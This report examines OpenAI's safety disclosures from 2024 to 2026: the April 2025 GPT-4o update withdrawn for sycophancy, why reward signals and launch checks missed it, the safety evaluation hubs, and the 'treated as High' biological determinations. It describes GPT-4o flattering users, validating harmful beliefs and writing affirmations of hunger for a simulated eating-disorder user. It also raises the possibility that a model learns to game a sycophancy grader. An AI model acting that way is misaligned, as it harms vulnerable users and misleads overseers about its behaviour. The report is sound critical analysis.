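OpenAI released GPT-4.5, GPT-4.1 and o3 under new names, so outsiders could at least see that a new model had come out and ask where its report was. But OpenAI also changes the model behind ChatGPT without changing the model's name, and in 2024 and early 2025 it usually disclosed these changes only in short release notes. One such update, in April 2025, made ChatGPT so sycophantic that OpenAI rolled the update back within days.

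### GPT-4o's updates

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, not counting new features such as voice and scheduled tasks.

| Date | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|
| August 12, 2024 | Users tended to prefer the new version, but OpenAI could not tell them exactly how its answers differed |
| September 3, 2024 | Better at using uploaded files and at remembering key parts of conversations |
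| November 20, 2024 | More natural writing and better work with uploaded files |
| January 29, 2025 | Training data up to June 2024 instead of November 2023; better with images, mathematics, science and code; more emoji |
| March 27, 2025 | Better at coding, following instructions and grasping what users imply; fewer emoji |
| April 25, 2025 | Better at choosing what to remember and at technical problems; "subtle changes" to make it more proactive and better at guiding conversations |

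None of the six notes included a safety test result or a preparedness determination. In the August note, OpenAI wrote that the version was "not a new frontier-class model", and it later made a similar argument for GPT-4.1. It posted that note four days after publishing the GPT-4o system card, which by then described an older version than the one in ChatGPT.

The missing results matter most for persuasion, where GPT-4o's rating had been borderline, because a model's persuasiveness depends heavily on how it writes and deals with people. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account of the April episode, says the company had made five major updates to GPT-4o since launch, focused on personality and helpfulness. Such changes could have raised or lowered the persuasion score. Persuasion remained a category in OpenAI's published framework until April 15, 2025, but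 none of the notes gave a new score.

The case for lighter reporting on small changes applies here too. But OpenAI said in the August note that measuring and explaining changes in a model's behaviour in detail was still a research problem. Without such measurements, the company cannot be confident that an update is minor.

### The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please or agree with users even when they are wrong or the answer could harm them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Flattery is the mild form, but OpenAI said the April version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article on the episode, cites a case reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger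 at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

OpenAI's two accounts and its release notes give the following sequence:

- On Thursday, April 24, OpenAI began releasing the update, and it finished on Friday.
- Over the weekend, it monitored early use and user feedback. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT gives the model, to reduce the problem quickly.
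- On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- On Tuesday, it recorded the reversal in the release notes.
- On Friday, May 2, it published its longer account.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's shorter account from earlier that week, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary, called this explanation "paper thin". The blogger Willison (2025), in *2nd May 2025*, had also found it thin, but he welcomed the longer account and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

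The commentary also cited a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and noted that this had been happening for some time before the update. These anecdotes do not show how common the problem was. Because the rollback restored an earlier version of the same model, they still give reason to doubt that it fully fixed the problem.

### How the training weakened the check on sycophancy

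After a model's initial training, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them with several reward signals and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals measure, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. Their relative weights help determine how the finished model behaves.

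A made-up example shows how changing the weights of reward signals can change which answer training favours. Suppose one signal measures quality and another measures approval, and the total reward is their weighted average. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.4 for approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If quality has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60, and training would push the model towards flattery.

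The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes favour answers that agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

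This explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it because OpenAI did not publish the weights, describe the primary signal or report results from training the model without the new ratings. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment. It was also unsure about the role of memory, which made sycophancy worse in some cases but did not clearly increase it overall.

### Why the launch checks passed the update

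OpenAI described four kinds of check that an updated model normally goes through before release.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of tests for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model feels to experienced staff who talk with it | Some testers felt its behaviour was slightly off |
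| Safety evaluations | Mainly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

The A/B tests were a poor check on sycophancy because they relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that had helped push the model towards agreement during training. If users like flattery in the short term, it raises a model's score in both training and the A/B tests.

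The safety tests, which could block a release, missed the problem because they mostly measured what a malicious person could get the model to do. A sycophantic model can harm someone who only wants advice. OpenAI had some tests for other kinds of bad behaviour, such as hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact) and deception, but used them mainly to track progress. It was also researching emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but had not yet made this work part of the launch process.

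OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time but had not explicitly included it in the hands-on testing. Some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The update had scored well, and OpenAI launched it despite the testers' unease because users in the trial had responded well. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. Testers probably feel uneasy about many updates that turn out to be harmless, and a company that acted on every such feeling would release very little. A specific test for sycophancy would have let OpenAI check the testers' concern by comparing the update with the previous version.

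### Why a preparedness determination would have missed it

A preparedness determination would almost certainly not have stopped the update. Flattering people more does not make a model better at hacking or designing weapons, so the update had no obvious chance of reaching a new threshold under version 2 of the framework. OpenAI says it checks for these risks only in models that might be at the frontier.

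Even if OpenAI had kept the persuasion category, it probably would not have helped either. OpenAI's tests for GPT-4o measured whether the model could move people towards a chosen political view. A sycophantic model strengthens whatever the user already thinks, which is close to the opposite.

The framework also sets a high threshold for severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Sycophancy could in principle cause harm on that scale because 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and four grave injuries per million users would total 2,000. There is no evidence that the April update did anything like this. But the framework's tests measure dangerous abilities and would not detect a small harm spread over a very large number of people.

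A system card with the usual general safety tests would also have lacked sycophancy results, since OpenAI had no sycophancy test to report. The most useful addition would have been a list of known limitations, which would have required staff to decide whether to include the testers' doubts.

### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI admitted that it had not announced the update properly because it expected the changes to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. In the two accounts, it promised to:

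- add sycophancy tests to its launch process;
- formally approve a model's behaviour before each launch, and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block it, even when A/B tests look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let users volunteer to try a model before release;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- announce even subtle updates, with an explanation of their known limitations;
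- give users more control over ChatGPT's behaviour, including a choice of personalities.

Outsiders can check only some of these promises. They cannot tell, for example, how much weight OpenAI now gives its expert testers. OpenAI has kept the last promise. By January 2026, according to OpenAI, users could choose a basic style and adjust ChatGPT's warmth and use of emoji. OpenAI also opened its Safety Evaluations Hub twelve days after publishing the longer account.

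### Sycophancy and emotional reliance in later reports

OpenAI published sycophancy results three months later, in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company tested models on fixed sets of messages that resembled real conversations and could provoke a sycophantic answer. The latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers were less common from the fast model than from GPT-4o, by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

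These are large improvements, but OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5. A model trained this way can learn to score well with a particular grader, so its score may improve more than its behaviour does. OpenAI did not say whether it used a different grader for the published results. The trials with real users add evidence from conversations that OpenAI had not selected in advance, but they would have the same problem if the same grader scored them. OpenAI also left out the score of the version it had withdrawn in April, and did not say what score would block a launch.

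OpenAI's next reports focused on people in distress. On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant, ChatGPT's default model, to recognise signs of distress and respond better. It described the change in that day's release notes but published the test scores 24 days later, in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The addendum has no preparedness section. It introduced two tests of how often a model's answers comply with OpenAI's policies, one on emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on ChatGPT or attachment to it) and one on users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania.

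| Test (higher is better) | August 15 version | October 3 version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.976 |
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.926 |

The August version gave an unacceptable answer in almost three quarters of the mental-health cases. OpenAI built the tests around situations its models handled badly, so this does not mean that most vulnerable users got such answers. OpenAI created the tests only after releasing the August version, so it had launched its default model without this check, months after the sycophancy episode. The October version did slightly worse on factual questions, with a hallucination rate of 52%, up from 49%.

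OpenAI then promised to add both tests to its standard testing for future models, in a statement quoted in *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts*, a commentary on the update. It did so two weeks later with GPT-5.1, reporting that GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than the October version on both tests, though better than the August one. Early measurements with real users also suggested a decline on emotional reliance, but with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating. A promise to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch need not cover every small decline, but OpenAI did not say how large a decline would block one.

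Independent testing supports the general trend. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models from several companies. In August 2026 it reported that newer models responded much better than older ones to people in obvious crisis, but still sometimes responded poorly in less clear-cut cases, such as fiction and role-play about suicide.

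These tests cover some sycophantic behavior but do not replace a test for sycophancy. A model can praise a bad business plan or encourage someone's anger at a relative in a conversation with no sign of psychosis or emotional dependence. OpenAI gave no sycophancy score in the October 2025 addendum, the GPT-5.1 addendum or its August 2026 report on updated GPT-5.6 models, so readers cannot tell from those reports whether the improvement measured in GPT-5 lasted.

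### Later reporting on updates

OpenAI has been inconsistent about announcing updates and their limitations. On June 6, 2025, five weeks after its promise, it withdrew a version of o4-mini released less than a week earlier to improve the length of the model's answers. Its automated monitoring had detected more content that might break the rules. OpenAI's model release notes have an entry for the withdrawal but none for the original update. On June 7, however, OpenAI described the known limitations of a voice update, including unintended sounds that resembled advertisements or background music.

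OpenAI did not continue that practice for all updates. The notes on changes to the Instant models in February, March and May 2026 describe improvements in tone and style but list no weaknesses in the new versions' behaviour. In February 2026, OpenAI disclosed that on January 10 it had accidentally reduced the time GPT-5.2 spent on problems in its "Extended" setting. It corrected the mistake on February 4.

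By August 2026, OpenAI was publishing full reports on some updates. On August 6, it replaced the default model in ChatGPT with updated versions of GPT-5.6 and published a card the same day. OpenAI gave the updated versions the same preparedness determination as the originals. The card also included scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant, so readers could track changes from version to version.

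The release of GPT-5.6 Sol tested OpenAI's promise to block launches even when A/B tests look good. In simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of the new model's messages complied with OpenAI's policies, down from 96.7% for the June version, so the share that did not comply tripled. OpenAI called the decline statistically significant but released the model because it had seen no increase in bad responses during trials with real users.

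The decision is easier to defend than the one in April 2025. This time OpenAI used the trials to look for harmful responses, not only to see whether people liked the model. The simulated users were also deliberately difficult, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than the 83.9% GPT-5.5 Instant got at its launch. But OpenAI published the evidence against the release without publishing the results of the trials it relied on to justify it.

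OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (September 2026) presented an open set of tests developed with more than 80 mental-health professionals. The tests cover everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies, so they come closer to the ordinary personal advice that OpenAI had neglected in April 2025. OpenAI's October 7 card for updated versions of GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna included results from MentalHealthBench, along with simulated conversations about mental health and separate tests for users under 18. OpenAI then issued an addendum, dated October 29, for another update to Luna.

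## The Safety Evaluations Hub and the Deployment Safety Hub

A system card describes a model at launch, so it goes out of date when OpenAI updates the model. To address this, OpenAI opened the Safety Evaluations Hub on May 14, 2025. Readers could choose a safety test on this web page and compare the scores of several models. OpenAI later opened the Deployment Safety Hub, a website that holds the system cards.

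OpenAI said in its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) that it would share results "on an ongoing basis" and update the page periodically. Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that the company intended to do so with "major model updates". OpenAI gave no schedule and did not say which updates were major.

### The four families of tests

The disallowed-content tests consist of requests for things OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful material or advice on committing crimes. An automated grader checks the model's answers, and the main score, "not_unsafe", is the share of answers that did not break the rules. A model could get a perfect score by refusing everything, so OpenAI also measures how often the model answers harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as translating "How do I build a bomb?" into Spanish.

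Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI tested its models' resistance to them using a collection written by human testers and an academic test called StrongReject. On the hub, the StrongReject score counted only the most effective 10% of attack techniques for each prompt. A model that resisted 18 of 20 techniques on a prompt would therefore score zero on it, rather than 90%.

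OpenAI measured hallucinations with SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA, a set of questions about people. The models could not search the web. Accuracy and the hallucination rate need not add up to 100%, because a model can decline to answer. In the GPT-5 card, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's small reasoning model got 22% of the SimpleQA questions right and hallucinated on 26%, while o4-mini got 24% right and hallucinated on 75%.

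The instruction-hierarchy tests check which instructions a model follows when they conflict. OpenAI's own system messages come first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The tests included the mathematics tutor test from the GPT-4.5 card, according to *Safety evaluations hub* (이, 2025), slides for a university seminar held six days after the launch.

The table compares o3's scores from OpenAI's system card with the ranges on the hub, as reported in eWEEK's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025).

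| Test | o3, in its system card | Models on the hub, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Disallowed content, standard set | 0.98 to 1, depending on the subject | About 0.99 for most |
| Harmless requests answered | 0.84 | 0.65 to 0.80 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 1 | 0.90 to 1 |
| StrongReject | 0.97 | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 0.49 | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 0.51 | 0.41 to 0.86 |
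| PersonQA accuracy | 0.59 | 0.17 to 0.70 |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 0.33 | 0.13 to 0.52 |

eWEEK concluded that the models were generally robust against attacks written by people but still vulnerable to automated ones. Much of that gap may come from the scoring, since the StrongReject figure covered only the attacks that worked best. In the o3 card, OpenAI reported the ordinary share of acceptable answers instead, which helps explain why o3's 0.97 is higher than anything on the hub.

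The scores for harmless requests are harder to reconcile. In the o3 card, o3 scored 0.84 and o1 scored 0.86, but the highest score eWEEK found on the hub was 0.80, for o3-mini. Unless the hub omitted both models, OpenAI must have used different prompts, model versions or grading.

The models did worst when a user contradicted a developer, following the developer in 15% to 77% of cases. This matters to companies that build products on these models, because they set a chatbot's rules through developer instructions.

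### What the hub left out

OpenAI called the results a "subset" of its safety evaluations and said they were meant only as a snapshot. At launch they covered only text, so they did not show how a model handled images or speech. None of the four families of evaluations tested for sycophancy, although the hub opened less than three weeks after the update that OpenAI withdrew for being sycophantic. 이's slides present the hub as OpenAI's response to that episode. The hub may have been a response to the general criticism, but it would not have revealed sycophancy in another model.

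The hub also had no preparedness results or determinations, and it did not cover hacking, biological weapons or AI research. OpenAI told readers to consider the scores alongside its system cards and "Preparedness Framework assessments", but it had published neither for GPT-4.1.

Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* reported that the hub included GPT-4.1. eWEEK gave ranges of scores but did not list GPT-4.1's separately. The only models it named as scoring below 0.99 for disallowed content were two 2024 versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4.1 probably scored about 0.99. GPT-4.1 answered between 65% and 79% of the harmless requests, since only o3-mini reached 80%.

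These results support OpenAI's statement that GPT-4.1 matched GPT-4o on the standard safety tests, at least for disallowed content. But nearly every model did well on that test, so matching GPT-4o was not much of an achievement. The instruction-hierarchy scores were more useful to developers, though OpenAI published them a month after it released GPT-4.1.

The hub was a poor substitute for the report critics had asked for because it did not cover severe risks or OpenAI's reasons for releasing the model.

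### Updates and saturated tests

At launch, OpenAI called the first family "harmful content", according to *OpenAI introduces safety evaluations hub for AI model performance tracking* (2025), and 이's slides of May 20 use the same name. A copy of the page headed "Last updated: May 14, 2025" has "disallowed content" instead. OpenAI appears to have made this trivial change without updating the date. The page also had no list of changes, so readers could not tell from it which models or scores OpenAI had added or removed since an earlier visit.

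Some of the tests soon became saturated, meaning that nearly every model scored so well that the results no longer showed meaningful differences. The standard disallowed-content test was saturated by July 2025, when OpenAI wrote in its card for ChatGPT agent that the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. In the o3 card, for example, o4-mini scored 0.93 for extremist propaganda and o3 had a perfect score, but o4-mini had failed only two of the category's 30 prompts.

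OpenAI introduced a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, which resemble real conversations and often span several messages. In August 2025, it said it would stop publishing the older set "in the near future". An outside tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, shows that the hub had the new benchmarks by February 2026 but still included the older set, which it described as largely saturated.

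The tutorial also lists the hub's SimpleQA test as "simpleqa-verified" but says it has 4,000 questions. SimpleQA Verified is a separate test of 1,000 questions that Google built from OpenAI's original, according to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified*. Either the tutorial gives the wrong name, or OpenAI changed the test and kept the old description. If OpenAI changed the test, earlier SimpleQA scores are not comparable with later ones.

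Replacing a saturated test is sensible, but it means that later scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. Like the mental-health tests of October 2025, the Production Benchmarks concentrate on cases that OpenAI's models handled badly, so a lower score than on the old set does not mean that a model has become less safe. In 2026, OpenAI piloted another check for GPT-5.4 Thinking to estimate how often ordinary users get a bad answer, using conversations representative of recent ChatGPT traffic with identifying details removed.

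### The Deployment Safety Hub

OpenAI had opened the Deployment Safety Hub by spring 2026 and may have opened it a few months earlier. OpenAI's index of the site's pages from around then includes models up to GPT-5.5, which came out in April. On August 19, 2026, the list of reports on OpenAI's main safety page still ended with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026, while the cards for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 were on the new hub. This suggests that OpenAI began publishing new cards there soon after GPT-5.3-Codex.

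Each section of a card on the hub has its own web page, so a reader can link directly to a section such as the cybersecurity results. Addenda and dated updates appear in the same list as full cards. Cards for retired models have a banner with a notice that the system is no longer in production and a link to the current card.

The collection was incomplete in spring 2026, when its index listed pages for o3, deep research and the GPT-5 models but none for the GPT-4o, o1 or GPT-4.5 system cards.

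The Safety Evaluations Hub let readers compare models on one page, but on the newer Deployment Safety Hub they have to open each card separately. In October 2025, OpenAI (2025) still listed the older hub in an overview of its safety work. By August 2026, its main safety page directed readers who wanted to "go deeper" to the Deployment Safety Hub, according to a copy stored by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' web pages. OpenAI seems to have replaced the older hub in practice, though it does not appear to have announced this.

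### Comparing models over time

The safest comparison is between models in the same table of a card. OpenAI usually includes the previous model's results, which it says come from that model's latest version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its scores directly with those in earlier cards, because the company's policies, graders and test sets change.

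o3's results show why. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that o3 got 49% of the SimpleQA questions right and hallucinated on 51%. In the GPT-5 card that August, the figures were 54% and 46%. OpenAI may have tested a newer version of o3. But o4-mini's accuracy rose by a similar amount, from 20% to 24%, which could also point to a change in the test or the grading.

SimpleQA still allows a rough comparison of ChatGPT's default models in 2025. The table combines results from the GPT-5 card and OpenAI's October addendum.

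| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5's fast model, in the launch card | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| The same model, August 15 version | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| The same model, October 3 version | 0.44 | 0.52 |

On these figures, the October model did no better than GPT-4o, and two months of updates had cancelled out GPT-5's improvement. With 4,000 questions, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about two percentage points, so the rise from 0.47 to 0.52 probably has another cause. It could come from a change in how OpenAI ran the test, since o3's rate moved by the same amount between two cards. Without a record of such changes, readers cannot tell whether the model got worse or the test changed.

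Comparisons with 2026 models are even harder. In the August 2026 card, OpenAI measured hallucinations with three other sets of prompts, including conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It tested jailbreaks with simulated attackers that adapt during a conversation, and called those results "directional rather than definitive". It also ran the capability tests at the models' highest reasoning settings but the safety tests at the lowest, which most people use, so the safety scores do not cover the higher settings that users can select.

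Even a model's name may not show which version a score belongs to. The August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna replaced the default models in ChatGPT, but users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions. OpenAI labelled the versions by month in the card, so readers can match the scores to the right model.

Outsiders could fill some of the gaps by rerunning old tests on new models. They can do this with SimpleQA, which is public, but not with PersonQA or OpenAI's own disallowed-content prompts. According to 이, OpenAI responded to a question on the hub about releasing its evaluations by saying that the page was for sharing results, but that it would make more tests public over time. Outsiders can't run even a public test on a model that OpenAI has withdrawn.

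### Changes after publication

The o3 card shows both the benefits and the weaknesses of publishing cards as web pages. When OpenAI added results on the model's reasoning a year after launch, it dated the new section April 24, 2026, so readers can tell that those results played no part in the release decision. But the publication date at the top of the page is March 1, 2024, more than a year before o3 came out. In the new section, OpenAI also says at one point that it is assessing GPT-5.2 Thinking, probably because someone copied the text from another card. Neither mistake affects the preparedness determination, but readers need accurate dates to judge whether a report was late.

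Readers have to compare saved copies to find changes that OpenAI doesn't mark with a dated note. The changes that ConductAtlas recorded in August and September 2026 were minor. OpenAI moved four older reports, including the o3 card, behind a "Load more" button on the main safety page. It also changed links to related articles on its main website's page for the GPT-5 card, and ConductAtlas found no substantive change to the safety assessment. Those records begin a year after OpenAI published the card, so they don't cover earlier edits.

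OpenAI made more significant changes to its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. It published the post shortly after 2 p.m. on September 3, 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, traced the changes through copies in an internet archive. The table shows the largest changes.

| Score | First version | Later that day | September 4 |
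|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, GPT-6 Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Hacking test, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 11.5%, under review |
| Advanced mathematics, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78% | 83% |
| Advanced mathematics, GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |

The changes did not all favour Astra. OpenAI raised the scores of two Anthropic models on a health test, and the higher hacking score for GPT-5.6 Sol made Astra's improvement over it look smaller. An OpenAI spokesperson said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the checkpoint, the software around the model and the run, and that the company had made corrections to give its best estimates. OpenAI was considering restoring Sol's lower hacking score because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers could not use.

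That explanation is reasonable, but it makes the published numbers less informative. If results vary by a few points, a reader cannot conclude much from the difference between hallucination rates of 4.2% and 2%, even though one is about half the other. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the Astra system card gave barely any details of the hallucination test, not even the number of questions, so readers could not work out the margin of error themselves.

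These edits were to a marketing post and are not evidence that OpenAI has secretly changed the results in a system card. They show how quickly published scores can change, and how much outsiders depend on someone having saved a copy. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, was not surprised by late changes but wanted companies to report what changed in an assessment whenever they revise a score. OpenAI could do this with a public version history for every card. Such a history would also have settled whether the official GPT-4.5 card ever contained the sentence saying that GPT-4.5 was not a frontier model, on which accounts conflict.

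## Models treated as High from July 2025

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent and said it would treat the product as High in the biological and chemical category, the first release to which it applied that threshold. "Treated as High" then became standard wording in the system cards for the GPT-5 models. It means that OpenAI applies the safeguards required for a High model without having concluded that the model is High.

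### From four levels to two thresholds

After OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels, readers could no longer tell from the ratings that a risk was growing before it became severe. Under version 2, deep research's medium rating for cybersecurity and o3-mini's low one would both become "below High". In the beta framework, OpenAI had said that monitoring "gradations of risk" would help it get ahead of escalating threats and tailor its safeguards.

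In return, the remaining levels became easier to interpret. OpenAI's April announcement tied each threshold to specific operational commitments. A High determination describes what a model can do, not whether its safeguards are good enough, so OpenAI cannot lower it by adding a filter.

The consequences of a High rating also changed. Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The beta framework had already let OpenAI release a dangerous model if safeguards lowered its score to medium, so the change is smaller than it sounds. But readers who remembered the old scale could easily, and wrongly, think OpenAI had promised not to release models rated High.

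### ChatGPT agent

ChatGPT agent combined deep research's ability to work through many sources with Operator's control of a web browser, and could also run code. OpenAI said in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had chosen "a precautionary approach", although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models had already been on the cusp of High and that this one was slightly better. It believed that recent improvements, though each might look minor, could together carry a model across the threshold. This is a good argument against comparing each model only with the one before it. If every model is a little better than the last, the evidence may never clearly change at any one release, and a company waiting for a jump could cross the threshold without noticing.

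OpenAI's reasoning implies that it could not rule out High capability, though it did not say so outright. If the tests had clearly placed the model below the threshold, precaution would have been largely unnecessary. OpenAI was firmer where it had the evidence. In the GPT-5.2 card that December, it said its results showed it could "rule this out" for AI self-improvement.

Under version 2 of OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews a model's test results and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for more research. "Treated as High" is not one of the possible determinations. The closest provision is OpenAI's promise to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal determination. OpenAI went further with ChatGPT agent by having the safeguards running at launch. The group recommended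 treating the release as High and found that the safeguards sufficiently reduced the risk.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed biology instructions that could be used for good or harm. It also monitored all the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and a reasoning model then checked whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI could ban users who sought dangerous help, and it invited selected researchers to look for ways around the protections. It also addressed the risk of helping experts work with known threats, which falls outside the High definition because that definition covers only novices.

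The card includes a long public summary of the internal Safeguards Report, with the threat model and some test results. The summary was the main benefit to outsiders because it let them examine the protections even though OpenAI had not settled whether the model needed them.

The determination is not evidence of a big jump in capability. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that the agent did better than o3 on tasks that benefited from gathering and analysing several sources, but performed at roughly o3's level on tasks where this helped little. OpenAI had placed o3 below High three months earlier.

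### The determinations from July to December 2025

The table shows how OpenAI described six releases. It placed all six below High in AI self-improvement.

| Date | Release | Biological and chemical | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 17 | ChatGPT agent | Treated as High, as a precaution | Below High, comparable to o3 |
| August 7 | GPT-5 | Treated as High, mainly to prepare for later updates | Below High |
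| November 12 | GPT-5.1 | Still treated as High, like GPT-5 | No plausible chance of reaching High |
| November 18 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Still treated as High, like GPT-5 | Below High, but OpenAI expects models to cross it "in the near future" |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 | Still treated as High, "on the cusp" | No plausible chance of reaching High |
| December 18 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Still treated as High, like other GPT-5 models | Below High, but OpenAI expects models to cross it "in the near future" |

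### How later models inherited the biological determination

In the introduction to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI repeated the precautionary wording it had used for ChatGPT agent. In the preparedness section, however, it said that GPT-5's reasoning model remained on the cusp of High capability, and that it was treating the model as High "primarily to ensure organizational readiness" for more capable updates.

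OpenAI had thus used the same phrase in two senses within three weeks. In July it suggested that small improvements might have carried a model over the threshold, but in August it was applying the safeguards early so that it would be ready for the next models. SecureBio found GPT-5 broadly similar to o3 in biology, which fits the August explanation. OpenAI also tested GPT-5's pro version separately in biology because the model was so close to the threshold.

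OpenAI's explanations then became shorter. It gave GPT-5.1's biological determination in one sentence, without scores. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), on a coding model, again said the company was following its approach to GPT-5, but this time included biology results. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, returned to the fuller wording about lacking definitive evidence and being on the cusp, but no longer mentioned precaution or readiness. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) extended the determination to GPT-5.2-Codex because the rest of the GPT-5 series had it.

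OpenAI kept testing new models when it reused the conclusion, but the scores could change while the conclusion stayed the same. On one multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, for example, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 77%, close to the 80% that experts reached by consensus. If refusals counted as correct answers, it scored higher than the experts. These results raise the question of whether OpenAI still thought the GPT-5 models were just short of High, although they don't show that the model could guide a novice through making a weapon. OpenAI didn't address that question for Codex-Max.

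It is also unclear which models the determination covered. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI referred both to the reasoning model and to "this launch", which included a faster model. It then treated GPT-5.1 as High without distinguishing between the Instant and Thinking versions. OpenAI later called GPT-5.5 Instant its first Instant model at High in the cybersecurity and biological categories. This could mean that it was the first to be High in both, or that the biological determination had never applied to earlier Instant models.

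OpenAI also used its terms imprecisely in the reports on GPT-5.1 and the two Codex models, where it wrote of treating the models as "High risk" in biology. Under version 2, High is a level of capability. Risk also depends on safeguards, so a very capable model with excellent safeguards could pose less risk than a weaker model with none.

The determination also became less prominent. The summary page for ChatGPT agent on OpenAI's main website, *ChatGPT agent System Card*, includes the High determination and the reason for it. On the equivalent page for GPT-5.2, *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, OpenAI wrote only that the safety measures were largely the same as before. Readers had to go to page 11 of the full GPT-5.2 card to find the determination.

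### The changing statements on cybersecurity

OpenAI's cybersecurity assessments moved unevenly towards the High threshold. The company placed ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 below it, then said on November 12 that GPT-5.1 had no plausible chance of reaching it. Six days later, OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as "very capable" in cybersecurity and said it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future.

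OpenAI gave the new warning because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max can continue a task after filling its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. This helps with hacking, which often involves trying many approaches and reading long logs. OpenAI kept the model below High because it did not perform consistently enough, and even occasional mistakes could prevent an attacker from operating at scale.

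The Safety Advisory Group agreed that the model should not be classified as High, but recommended harder cybersecurity tests, faster investment in safeguards, and continued efforts to ensure that outside testers could draw out a model's full abilities. It also suggested examining whether the framework's two kinds of cyber harm were too narrow. OpenAI published this advice, which gave readers a much better idea of how worried its reviewers were than the label "below High" could have given alone.

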